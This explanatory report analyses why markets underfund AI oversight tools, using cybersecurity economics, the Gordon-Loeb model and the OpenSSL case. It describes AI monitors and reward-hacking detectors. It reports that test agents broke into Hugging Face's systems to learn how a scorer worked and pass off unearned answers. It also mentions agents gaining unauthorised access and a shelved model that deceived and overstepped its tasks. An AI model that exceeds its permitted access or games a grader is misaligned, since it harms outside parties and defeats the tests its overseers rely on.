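# Why markets underprovide AI oversight infrastructure: lessons from the economics of cybersecurity

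## AI oversight infrastructure and who pays for it

AI oversight infrastructure consists of the tools and institutions for watching what AI systems do, testing them, recording their failures and checking their makers' claims about them. Its main parts are monitors, logs, test suites, incident databases and independent auditors. Companies that train AI models (developers) build much of it for themselves. Companies that use those models in their products or operations (deployers) buy some, and nonprofits, specialist firms and government institutes supply the rest. Much of the harm it could prevent would fall on people outside these groups. Economists have studied a similar arrangement in computer security for 25 years and have a fairly well-developed explanation of why firms buy too little protection.

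### The parts

A monitor is software, often itself an AI model, that reads an AI system's actions or reasoning and flags or blocks what looks harmful. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has used since June 2026. After each of Claude's responses, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude reports whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should look at it, and whether Claude refused, and gives a one-sentence reason. On Claude Fable 5, the monitor flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they don't count harm that both systems miss.

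Other monitors read a model's internal activity instead of its words. Anthropic wants them because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading the written reasoning may catch less (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Anthropic already runs monitors in production based on tools that translate internal activity into text, though its interpretability team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the outside firm Goodfire, presents detectors that pick up an internal signal when a model is cheating on its task. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) reports that monitors are now the main form of oversight for the agents that developers run inside their own companies, and that developers often build these monitors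 from their own internal models.

Logs record what an agent did and, where it wrote down its reasoning, why. They matter most after something has gone wrong. In July 2026, agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The research groups METR and Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing the episode. Their evidence consisted mainly of about 1,300 transcripts (Henry 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*).

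A test suite is a collection of tasks or attacks for checking a model or its safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system, completed in October 2026, that searches for ways past the filters guarding against biological-weapons misuse. The company aimed for the system to match the combined findings of the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. It compared the system with bounties it ran between April and September, and announced that it had met the goal early.

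Incident databases collect failures so that others can learn from them. The AI Incident Database, which anyone can search for free, lists well over a thousand. Developers also publish their own records. For example, Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists a report from 9 October 2026 on unintended actions by Claude during evaluations and internal use. The company selects the examples in such a report.

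Independent auditors check developers' claims. In October 2026, three METR researchers reviewed part of Anthropic's report on the dangers of its own models (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They worked only from that report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. They expect different terms for later work.

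| Part | Who builds it | Who pays | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors | Developers and some specialist firms | Developers and deployers | The firm that runs the monitor, and anyone whom the agent would have harmed |
| Logs | Whoever runs the agent | The same firm | The firm, and later investigators and victims |
| Test suites | Developers, researchers, government institutes | Developers, donors, taxpayers | The developer, its customers, possible victims of misuse |
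| Incident databases | Nonprofits and developers | Donors and developers | Everyone who designs, buys or regulates AI |
| Independent auditors | Nonprofits, firms, government institutes | Donors, taxpayers or the developer under audit | Customers, investors, regulators, the public |

The last two columns match best where a tool mainly protects its buyer. A filter that stops a company's chatbot from leaking the company's own customer list is an ordinary product, because the firm that pays for it also avoids the loss. A monitor that stops the company's agent from breaking into someone else's server mainly protects the server's owner, who is not a party to the sale. Most tools protect both the buyer and outsiders to some degree. Anthropic's misuse monitor protects potential victims of Claude's users, but it also spares Anthropic the embarrassment and legal trouble of having helped an attacker.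 Zhang and colleagues point out that the monitor is also cheap to run, which probably makes it easier for Anthropic to justify.

Internet security offers some evidence that oversight tools sell more readily when they benefit the buyer directly. In their 2006 review, *The Economics of Information Security*, Anderson and Moore compared security protocols that had spread with others that had not. SSH, for logging in to a distant machine safely, and IPsec, for encrypting network traffic, gave each firm that installed them an internal benefit, so firms could adopt them one at a time. The benefit of adopting secure versions of the internet's domain name and routing systems depended on how many others joined. Firms that wait for others to go first may put off adopting such a technology indefinitely.

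### How economics entered computer security

In 2001 the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* that insecurity is "at least as much due to perverse incentives" as to technical flaws. Until about 2000 most specialists had treated it as a technical problem, to be solved with better cryptography, firewalls and testing. Anderson's general rule was to expect trouble wherever the party that could protect a system is not the party that suffers when the protection fails.

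One of his examples came from the economist Hal Varian. In early 2000, attackers flooded well-known websites with traffic from large numbers of poorly protected computers they had taken over. Varian observed that a computer owner might happily spend $100 on antivirus software to protect the machine from attack, but would hardly spend $1 to stop it from being used to attack Amazon or Microsoft, even if the software were identical. He proposed making network operators pay for floods that came from their networks. The operators could then press their customers to install protection or include it in the subscription.

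Anderson also explained why sellers neglect security even when they know how to provide it. The first copy of a program costs a lot to produce and further copies cost almost nothing, users benefit from choosing what others have chosen, and switching later is expensive. The first seller to arrive tends to win such a market. It is therefore "perfectly rational behaviour" to ship a product quickly and get it right by version 3, though critics attribute this attitude to Microsoft's character. Strict security may even drive away the outside programmers a young platform needs.

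Five years later, Anderson and Moore described the economics of information security as a thriving discipline. Its explanations are still stronger than its measurements, and that weakness carries over when its ideas are applied to AI. *Understanding Cyber Market Failures* (Healey, Kaplan and McNeill, 2025) describes the literature on those failures as "mostly consisting of anecdotes and examples". It also quotes Harry Coker, then the US national cyber director, complaining that little is known about the gap between the risk a business has reason to reduce and the risk society would want it to reduce.

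### The concepts, with AI examples

Suppose that a monitor costs a deployer $1 million a year and prevents harm that would otherwise average $3 million a year. If $2.5 million of that harm falls on strangers who never send the deployer a bill, the deployer saves only $500,000 by buying the monitor, and will do better without it. Everyone taken together would be $2 million better off with it. The $500,000 is the firm's private loss, the part of the harm that it bears itself. The $2.5 million is the outside loss, which economists call an externality. (Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb later built a formal model of the firm's half of this sum.)

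Actual cases lack such neat numbers. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models under test gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because an outside contractor's test environment was misconfigured. Anthropic's spending on the investigation and on better containment and monitoring afterwards is private loss. Any money the systems' owners spent finding and repairing the damage is outside loss, unless Anthropic repaid them.

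Losses to outsiders can also come from many small sources at once. Healey and colleagues contrast the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, where one company's weak security disrupted fuel supplies for millions, with the 2016 Mirai attack, in which teenagers used hundreds of thousands of poorly protected webcams and similar devices. In an AI equivalent of Mirai, thousands of deployers would each leave a minor agent unmonitored, and none would cause enough harm to be worth suing.

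A public good is something everyone can use once it exists, whether or not they paid for it. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues released the code for a tool that turns a model's internal activity into readable text, along with trained versions for popular open models (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). Rival developers can use it without having paid for the research. Anthropic had its own reason to pay, since the tool had helped in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. A tool that no single developer needed enough to fund for its own use would have had no such sponsor.

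Information asymmetry means one side of a deal knows more about quality or risk than the other can check. A developer knows how its model did in every internal test, while a hospital considering buying access knows only what the developer published. At its worst, this produces a market for lemons, in which buyers will not pay for quality they cannot see and good products disappear.

Adverse selection is the tendency of the riskiest parties to be the most eager to buy insurance or obtain a certificate. If an insurer charged every deployer the same price for insurance against AI mistakes, the deployers with the riskiest agents would be the most eager to buy it. Moral hazard arises after the purchase, when an insured deployer may stop reading its agents' logs because the insurer will pay for any mistakes the deployer misses.

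A firm is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages it could owe. If the agent of a start-up with $20 million in assets does $1 billion of damage, the start-up can pay only 2% of the bill, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no reason to prevent the other $980 million. Even highly valued start-ups can be tempted to gamble. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring the most capable AI models, argues that their owners and managers probably still feel pressure to keep the company alive, as well as pressure from the race for market dominance.

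### Does AI have the same problem?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, lists market failures among four kinds of obstacle to managing AI risk. Companies have less reason to invest in preventing harm when it is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and much of the harm from AI falls on third parties. The report gives the example of a system that lets people make sexual images of someone without their consent. The product's price doesn't reflect the harm to the victim.

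Bengio and colleagues argue that competition makes this problem worse, because a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. Governments that see AI as a strategic contest face a similar choice. Victims can sue under existing law, but Bengio and colleagues are unsure how well this will work, because a harm may be hard to trace to any design decision and responsibility is spread across the developer, the application builder, the deployer and the user.

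All this is plausible, but it is mostly theory. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) acknowledged that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market "are currently lacking", and the market-failure passage in the 2026 edition does not supply them. The 2025 edition based its case on economic principles and on other industries, such as early commercial airlines that cut corners on safety when margins were thin. It also pointed to the cost structure that Anderson had described in software: training GPT-4 cost an estimated $40 million, while answering one query costs a few cents. It gave the main counterargument too, that developers who release risky models may lose their users' trust, which over the long run could reward safety more than short-term competition suggests.

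Evidence since then is mixed. Anthropic's examples show that developers have built monitors without being forced to, so reputation and self-protection clearly provide some incentive. But a monitor only helps if it is running. Henry quotes OpenAI's statement that its existing monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running during the Hugging Face incident. A simple lapse would explain why it wasn't running as well as a decision about money would.

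The effect of competition shows in what companies say they will do alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's share prospectus, concludes that Anthropic will accept evaluators working inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will slow development only if the whole industry does. This is roughly what the theory predicts, because a company loses far less market share by hosting a few evaluators than by releasing late.

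### What anyone spends

The best available figures cover the market for tools that companies buy. The research firm Gartner (2026) forecast in August that spending on "securing AI" would reach $2.84 billion in 2026, up 83% from the year before, and $4.78 billion in 2027. The 2026 total includes $508 million for securing AI applications, $433 million for controlling how AI is used, $275 million for governance platforms and $251 million for gateways. Nearly half of it, $1.37 billion, is categorized as "other". Judging by the named categories, most of this money pays for protecting the buyer, such as by preventing data leaks and keeping its use of AI within the rules. Some of that protection will extend to outsiders, but the forecast can't be used to estimate how much.

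Gartner (2026) projected in July that customers would spend $64 billion on AI models and platforms in 2026. The securing-AI market is about 4% of that, and about 0.1% of the $2.53 trillion that Gartner (2026) forecast in January for AI spending of every kind. The 4% is more informative because the larger total includes a lot of spending on servers and data centres. The January forecast also lists $51 billion for "AI cybersecurity", but that is a separate category, and including it would badly inflate any estimate of oversight spending.

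Even the narrow figures are uncertain. Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (February 2026) put spending on AI governance at $492 million for 2026. Six months later, the firm's figure for governance platforms was $275 million. The two figures may not cover the same things, but treating either as the size of the market could mean an error of almost a factor of two.

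No reliable industry-wide figure exists for how much developers spend on monitoring, testing and auditing their models, or for how much of the world's oversight spending protects people other than the buyer. Paper counts are a poor substitute because they don't measure spending, and companies keep some safety work unpublished for good reasons. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) found 80 technical safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024.

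Requiring companies to report a safety budget would not settle the matter either. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) asked experts about measures that compare investment in safety with investment in capabilities. A common worry was that companies would game the numbers, and several experts doubted that anyone could clearly define the two kinds of work. A monitor that makes an agent safe enough to sell, for example, is hard to classify as one or the other.

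## The Hugging Face intrusion: losses that fall on outsiders

Between 9 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets and had no part in the test. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of exercises that require an agent to break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 exercises had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and agents that were stuck looked for help elsewhere. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release drove most of the intrusion, and agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, played a smaller part.

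The agents gained nothing from attacking Hugging Face. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) cites METR and Redwood Research as saying that the agents had already found a way to produce the answers without solving the exercises. The agents attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could pass those answers off as honest. But OpenAI's own version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had reached its answer, so the attack did not improve their scores.

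Hugging Face's detection software flagged the intrusion, and the company announced it on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) without knowing who was responsible. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI got in touch the next day "in its capacity as a Hugging Face customer" to ask whether its own data was affected. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that the attackers were its own agents, and it admitted this publicly a day later. The two companies had a business relationship, with OpenAI as the buyer, but neither has described any agreement about the risks of OpenAI's tests.

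The alert that started OpenAI's investigation, on 19 July, came from a tool guarding OpenAI's own network, which the agents were also attacking. A firm that weighs only its own losses would protect itself this way and leave outsiders less protected. But the alert is weak evidence that OpenAI did so, since every company's security tools watch its own network first. OpenAI also had monitors that read its models' reasoning, and it used them on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests.

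### Who paid

Hugging Face fixed the vulnerability, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the stolen credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. It also hired outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to the authorities. Its disclosure gives no figure for the cost. Safeguards can also impose losses on outsiders, and those of other developers added to Hugging Face's work. When the company tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading commercial models, the providers' filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face had to switch to an open model on its own hardware.

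The agents took much less than they could have. Within 13 hours of first running code on Hugging Face's systems, they had administrator-level access to several of its computer clusters. The company's technical timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), lists only five customer datasets that they opened, all apparently connected with the benchmark or a related one. They also read some operational records of search queries. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models it hosts for the public.

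Smaller losses fell on a wider group of outsiders. Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts. It has about 18 million individual users, so if one in a hundred spent ten minutes on this, they spent 30,000 hours in total, and no one will bill OpenAI for that time. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in an update to its first statement that the agents also used four accounts on four other services. Hundreds of corporate security chiefs reviewed the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which aims to help other companies prepare for a similar attack.

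OpenAI itself spent a good deal on its response. By early August it had used 3 million hours of GPU time to search more than 7 billion logs. Experts consulted for *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) valued that computing at $4 million to $15 million, though it may have come out of OpenAI's existing research budget. OpenAI also hired the security firm CrowdStrike, locked away the research model and delayed training runs while preparing to sell shares to the public.

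OpenAI may well, then, have lost more than Hugging Face did. Hugging Face's owners show no sign of lasting damage. Seven weeks after the disclosure, Nvidia agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion, and Forlini (2026) suggests in *Hugging Face goes from a 'scrappy' startup named after an emoji* that publicity from the attack helped attract the offer. But a firm deciding how much to spend on monitoring has to consider every incident it might cause. If the same agents had pursued a different goal, or had attacked a hospital instead of Hugging Face, the ratio of outsiders' losses to OpenAI's own could have been very different.

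### What Hugging Face asked for and what it received

In a post on 25 July, after meeting OpenAI executives, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the agents' traces, which record what engineers asked the agents to do and each step the agents took. He also asked for $100 million worth of computing to help Hugging Face's community build cyber defences. That figure is the value of the help he requested, not an estimate of damage, and it far exceeds any loss anyone has shown Hugging Face suffered.

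By 27 July OpenAI had not publicly committed to either, and The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* observed that the company had little obvious incentive to do so. Four days later, in a CNN interview covered by Novak (2026) in *Hugging Face Doesn't Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*, Delangue described "good conversations" with OpenAI. He said he didn't want to sue because Hugging Face had about 200 people and neither the legal resources nor the will for a court fight.

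Hugging Face did receive help with its forensic investigation and a place in OpenAI's trusted-access programme, which lets defenders use its models for security work. OpenAI partly answered the request for traces in August. It published a 37-page report and gave METR and Redwood the transcripts used in their separate study, but did not disclose the exact instructions it had given the agents.

In a CBS News interview on 2 August (*Transcript*, 2026), Delangue also called for companies to disclose attacks by their agents and for the law to hold them accountable. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, asked why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. Proving intent could be difficult. A civil claim would not face quite the same obstacle. As a victim outside the test, Hugging Face had at least not signed one of the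 contracts that cap what software vendors owe their customers, but it still preferred to negotiate.

### The Gordon-Loeb model

How much should a firm spend to prevent such an incident? Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, of the University of Maryland, gave the standard answer for computer security in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). Their model has four quantities:

- v is the probability of a breach if the firm spends nothing extra on security.
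- z is the amount of extra spending.
- S(z, v) is the probability of a breach that remains after the firm has spent z.
- L is the firm's private loss if the breach happens. (In the original, L also allows for the chance that anyone attacks at all.)

If the firm spends nothing, the risk stays where it was, so S(0, v) = v. Further spending always lowers the risk, but each dollar lowers it by less than the one before. The firm's net benefit is the expected loss it avoids, minus what it spends:

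[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

To find the best budget z*, differentiate with respect to z and set the result to zero. With S_z for the slope of S as spending rises, this gives the first-order condition:

−S_z(z*, v) × L = 1

The firm should keep spending until the last dollar reduces its expected loss by one dollar. If even the first dollar saves less than that, the firm should spend nothing.

Gordon and Loeb then examined two broad families of formulas for S. In both, the best budget never exceeded 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss vL, and was often well below that. They left open whether this limit held more generally. Jan Willemson showed in 2006 that it doesn't, by constructing cases in which a firm should spend 50% or even close to 100% of its expected loss.

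Yuliy Baryshnikov proved in 2012 that the rule does hold if S is log-convex in z, meaning that the logarithm of S is a convex function of spending. Each extra dollar then removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before it.

The proof is short. Let h be the proportional rate at which spending is reducing the risk at the optimum, so h = −S_z/S. The first-order condition then gives S(z*, v) = 1/(hL). Because earlier dollars worked at least as well in proportional terms, the risk must have started at least e^(hz*) times higher, which means v ≥ e^(hz*)/(hL). Rearranging:

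z*/(vL) ≤ hz* × e^(−hz*)

An expression of the form x × e^(−x) is never greater than 1/e, the value it takes at x = 1.

The condition would fail if every dollar spent removed the same amount of risk. Suppose a firm with an expected loss of $256,000 could eliminate the risk at that constant rate for $200,000. Each dollar would save $1.28, so the firm should spend the whole $200,000, or 78% of its expected loss. Containing an AI agent may depart even further from the condition, because closing nine exits achieves little if the agent finds the tenth. The 37% rule seems a safer guide for monitoring, where the first checks probably catch the most obvious misconduct and later ones catch less, but nobody has measured S for either containment or monitoring.

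### Adding the outsiders

In 2015 Gordon and Loeb, with William Lucyshyn and Lei Zhou, extended the model in *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms*. To find the budget that is best for everyone, they added the outside loss to L and solved the same problem again. Their example uses this formula for the remaining risk:

S(z, v) = v / (αz + 1)^β

Here α and β describe how well spending works. With β = 1, the best budget is:

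z* = (√(vαL) − 1) / α

The example sets v = 0.64, α = 0.00001 and L = $400,000. Then vαL is 2.56, its square root is 1.6, and the firm spends 0.6/0.00001 = $60,000. That lowers the probability of a breach from 64% to 40%. If a breach would also cost outsiders $400,000, counting their loss raises L to $800,000 and the socially optimal spending to $126,274.

In the AI case, z is a deployer's monitoring budget and v is the chance that an unmonitored agent causes a serious incident. If outsiders lose ten times as much as the firm, an incident costs $4.4 million in total. The square root of vαL is then about 5.3066, and the optimal budget for society is about $430,660. The firm still spends $60,000, or 14% of that. These numbers are illustrative, and neither the 64% chance nor the factor of ten comes from data on AI.

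| Outside loss per incident | Best budget for everyone | Risk left at that budget | The firm's $60,000 as a share | Total cost at $60,000 | Total cost at the best budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $60,000 | 40% | 100% | $220,000 | $220,000 |
| $400,000 | $126,274 | 28% | 48% | $380,000 | $352,548 |
| $4,000,000 | $430,660 | 12% | 14% | $1,820,000 | $961,320 |

Total cost here means spending plus everyone's expected losses. When outsiders stand to lose as much as the firm, its underspending adds only about $27,000 to total cost, even though it spends less than half of what it should. When they stand to lose ten times as much, it adds about $859,000. The firm has no reason to fix this by itself. Raising its budget to $430,660 would leave it about $259,000 worse off, because nearly all the extra protection would benefit outsiders.

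The formula also implies that a firm whose private loss is below $156,250 spends nothing, however much outsiders could lose, because even its first dollar would save it less than a dollar. Start-ups that cannot pay for the harm they cause could easily fall below this threshold.

### Model providers and deployers

Most AI products involve at least two firms that could spend money on safety: the provider that trains the model and the deployer that builds a product on it. Tsoy modelled this supply chain in October 2026 and concluded that the two may err in opposite directions. The provider may spend too little, because its safety work improves every product built on the model but it can charge for only part of that benefit. Competing deployers may spend more than would maximize the industry's profit, because part of what each gains from a safer product is customers taken from rivals.

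Suppose that a fix would cost the provider $1 million and be worth $3 million to its deployers, but the provider could recover only a fifth of that, or $600,000, through higher prices. It would leave the fix undone. Meanwhile two deployers might each spend $1 million on safety features in the hope of winning $2 million of business from the other. If both do it, the customers stay where they are and the two firms are $2 million poorer between them. (These figures are invented for the example and are not Tsoy's.)

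Deployers aren't necessarily spending too much from society's point of view, because the extra $2 million may protect users and, to some extent, strangers. But competition mainly rewards safety that protects buyers rather than outsiders like Hugging Face. Tsoy's model also leaves out catastrophic risks, so it gives no reason to think that deployers would spend enough to prevent them.

The July intrusion belongs on the provider's side of the model. No deployer was involved, and customers could not have rewarded OpenAI for running a safer test because they did not know about it.

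### The case that the market works

Eli Dourado argued in *Is There a Cybersecurity Market Failure?* (2012) that an externality doesn't prove a market failure. Older work in economics supports him. Ronald Coase showed in 1960 that people who harm each other can sometimes bargain to a good outcome without a regulator. Two years later, James Buchanan and William Craig Stubblebine pointed out that an externality may exist without changing what anyone should do. For example, a warehouse owner who installs sprinklers to save the stock also protects the neighbours. If further fire protection wouldn't be worth its cost even after counting the benefit to the neighbours, there is no reason to require it.

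Sceptics can also point out that developers already make sacrifices for caution. After the July incident, OpenAI paused part of its training on models meant for release and moved staff to security and alignment. In late August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. OpenAI also shelved a finished product, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it had permission to do.

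All of this is consistent with the Gordon-Loeb model. In the example, a firm with no concern for outsiders still spends $60,000, so a developer's spending on caution doesn't show that it spends enough. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is especially hard to interpret. A model that deceives people and oversteps its instructions is a bad product, so OpenAI would have had good reason to hold it back even if no outsider had been at risk.

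The spending after July fits the model just as well. The incident probably raised OpenAI's estimate of its own losses, since investors and Congress were now watching. In the example, a firm that raises its estimate of L from $400,000 to $800,000 increases its budget to $126,274, even if it cares no more about outsiders than before. Reputational damage can partly substitute for a lawsuit, but only when somebody finds out who caused the harm. Hugging Face detected these agents during the intrusion, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server.

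Bargaining looks less promising, because Hugging Face had no reason before the attack to think it was a target, and OpenAI could hardly have negotiated with every company its agents might reach. The two did cooperate afterwards, probably in part because they already worked together. The owners of a minor service that an agent had used for storage would have less bargaining power.

Dourado's objection has force when a safeguard is cheap and works all at once. OpenAI had monitors that it could have run on these tests, probably for less than the investigation cost. They might still have missed the agents. OpenAI's claim that monitoring would have caught them in time was about the system it was using by late August, which it had improved with hindsight from the investigation. But if the July version had a good chance of working, OpenAI's private interest was enough to justify running it, and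 outside losses can't explain why OpenAI didn't. Misjudging the risk explains it better. Staff had seen an agent get onto the internet without permission in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July didn't learn how significant this was. Gordon and Loeb assume that a firm knows v and S, and OpenAI evidently didn't.

A regulator would not know the size of the outside losses either. Suppose they only equal the firm's own losses, but a rule forces the firm to spend $430,660 because officials believe they are ten times as large. The total cost is about $527,000, compared with $380,000 if the government had left the firm alone. If the officials are right, underspending is still the more expensive mistake. The case for intervention therefore depends heavily on the size of the outside losses, which is mostly unknown for AI agents. Insurers would normally help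 price these losses, but some are trying to exclude them from coverage.

### Privacy law and missing logs

The International Center for Law and Economics, a research group that is generally wary of regulation, argues that firms underspend on logging what their agents do because privacy law is unclear, not because of the market. An agent that handles a company's email will fill its logs with other people's messages. European data protection law requires firms to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it, so a deployer can't be sure how detailed a log it may keep or for how long. It may also have to protect the logs it keeps from thieves and hand them over in a lawsuit.

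In the Gordon-Loeb model, legal risk works like a tax on logging. If every dollar of logging also brings 50 cents of expected legal costs, the firm stops when its last dollar saves $1.50 instead of $1, and its budget falls from $60,000 to about $30,600. Clarifying the law could therefore nearly double the firm's spending at little cost to the government. That is well worth doing, but it would only return the firm to its private optimum. If outside losses were ten times the firm's own, its budget would still be about $370,000 below the social optimum.

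Privacy law doesn't seem to have kept OpenAI from logging its agents' activity in July. The company had billions of logs to search afterwards, and the agents were working through exercises, where customers' personal data would rarely appear. Deployers whose agents read customers' messages may have more reason to limit logging, but it isn't known how many keep thinner logs because of privacy law.

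## OpenSSL and Heartbleed: shared tools that few pay for

OpenAI had little reason to spend money protecting strangers. Companies also underfund tools that protect them when anyone can use those tools for free. The best-known example is OpenSSL, a free software library that encrypts traffic between websites and their visitors. Programmers have maintained it since 1998. By 2014 the popular web server programs Apache and Nginx relied on it, as did many mail servers and databases.

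On 7 April 2014 the OpenSSL project disclosed a flaw, known as Heartbleed, in an optional feature that lets one computer check that another is still connected. One computer sends a short message and states its length, and the other sends the message back. OpenSSL did not check the stated length against the message's actual length. An attacker could send almost nothing, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive up to 64 kilobytes of whatever was stored next to the message in the server's memory. That could include passwords, customers' data or the secret key with which the site proved its identity. The fix was a simple check that discards any message shorter than its stated length. The faulty code had been in OpenSSL's releases for two years.

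Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues estimated in *The Matter of Heartbleed* that between 24% and 55% of encrypted sites in the top million were initially vulnerable, including at least 44 of the top 100 sites. Netcraft, which surveys the web more broadly, found the feature containing the flaw switched on at 17.5% of encrypted sites, which held about half a million certificates. Durumeric and colleagues found no sign of attacks before the disclosure, but attempts began within a day and came from almost 700 sources. The 500 most popular sites all installed the fix within 48 hours, but 3% of encrypted sites in the top million were still vulnerable almost two months later.

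### Who maintained OpenSSL

Steve Marquess, who raised money for the project, described its finances in an April 2014 post that Zeus News carries. OpenSSL received about $2,000 a year in donations. Its foundation also sold support and consulting but had never taken in $1 million in a year. Only one developer, Stephen Henson, worked on OpenSSL without another job. Marquess told LinuxInsider that the rest were "mostly part-time volunteers with full-time day jobs". In the week after the news of Heartbleed broke, about 200 people donated a total of $9,000. Marquess thought the project needed at least six full-time people and that the companies and governments using OpenSSL should pay for them.

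Some OpenSSL users were already paying for new features or help with their own systems, but very few contracts covered code review or general maintenance. American defence agencies had also spent substantial sums over a decade to get OpenSSL certified for government use, but Marquess thought this work did nothing to improve the software's overall quality.

More money might not have prevented Heartbleed. The foundation was short of people as well as cash, and had about $100,000 of signed contracts that no qualified developer had time to work on. Large companies with plenty of both had used the code for two years without reporting the flaw. Neel Mehta, a Google employee, found it on 21 March. Google patched its own servers that day and told the OpenSSL team on 1 April. The Finnish firm Codenomicon found the flaw independently the next day. But hardly anyone was paying for routine review that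 might have caught it sooner.

### What industry paid afterwards

On 24 April the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports free software, announced the Core Infrastructure Initiative, a shared fund for neglected projects. By the end of May it had 17 corporate backers, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Facebook. According to the Linux Foundation (2014), the fund would pay for two full-time OpenSSL developers and a security audit of the code, and support two other projects.

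Nearly all the money came in the first eight weeks. Internet News' *Linux Foundation Core Infrastructure Initiative Funding Hits $5.4 Million* (2014) reported that figure on 30 May, and eWeek (2015) put the total at roughly $5.5 million over three years. Split evenly among the 17 backers, the total comes to about $108,000 each per year, less than many of them would have paid one senior engineer. An article in ACM Queue that summer called IT security "a game you can win only by losing first" and warned that OpenSSL was not the only neglected project.

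Later events confirmed this. In December 2021 a flaw in Log4j, a free logging library maintained by volunteers, let attackers run their own code on servers around the world. In 2024 a Microsoft engineer accidentally discovered a back door in XZ Utils, a compression tool included in most versions of Linux. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had planted it after spending more than two years winning the trust of the tool's lone maintainer, who had described XZ Utils as an unpaid hobby project.

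The funding nevertheless outlasted the first scare. In 2020 the Linux Foundation replaced the initiative with the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). Alpha-Omega, an OpenSSF grant programme with money from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, began in February 2022 (Alpha-Omega, *2024 Annual Report*, 2025), two months after the Log4j flaw became public. OpenSSF's *Alpha-Omega 2023 Annual Report* (2024) mentions another audit of OpenSSL. OpenSSL now has a corporation, which has paying customers and drew more than 400 people to a conference in Prague in 2025 (OpenSSL Corporation, 2026).

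OpenSSF's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) reports an investment of $5.8 million in 14 critical projects that year, about three times the Core Infrastructure Initiative's average annual budget. But OpenSSF also scores 500,000 projects by how critical they are, and most of those will never receive a grant.

In March 2026 seven organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave another $12.5 million (Linux Foundation, 2026). By then AI had added to the maintainers' work, so part of the AI companies' gift pays to deal with a problem that their own products helped to create. Techzine's *Linux Foundation receives $12.5 million for open source security* describes how the maintainer of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended its bug bounty because of a flood of automatically generated reports.

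### Why each firm waits for another

Suppose a tool costs 10 to build and is worth 6 to each of five firms. Together they value it at 30, so it is worth building. But a firm that built it alone would lose 4, so none does. If all five split the cost, each would pay 2 and gain 4.

Each firm does better still if the others pay. Four firms could build the tool for 2.5 each and still gain 3.5, while the fifth would gain the full 6 without paying, which economists call free-riding. Even two firms could build it for 5 each and gain 1. Every firm can therefore hope that some of the others will build the tool without its help, but if they all wait, nobody gets it.

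Conditional pledges can help. When each firm pledges 2 only if the other four do too, a firm that refuses loses the tool and misses out on a gain of 4. A common fund makes such pledges easier to arrange. The Core Infrastructure Initiative's backers, however, paid so little that good publicity alone may have been enough reason to contribute.

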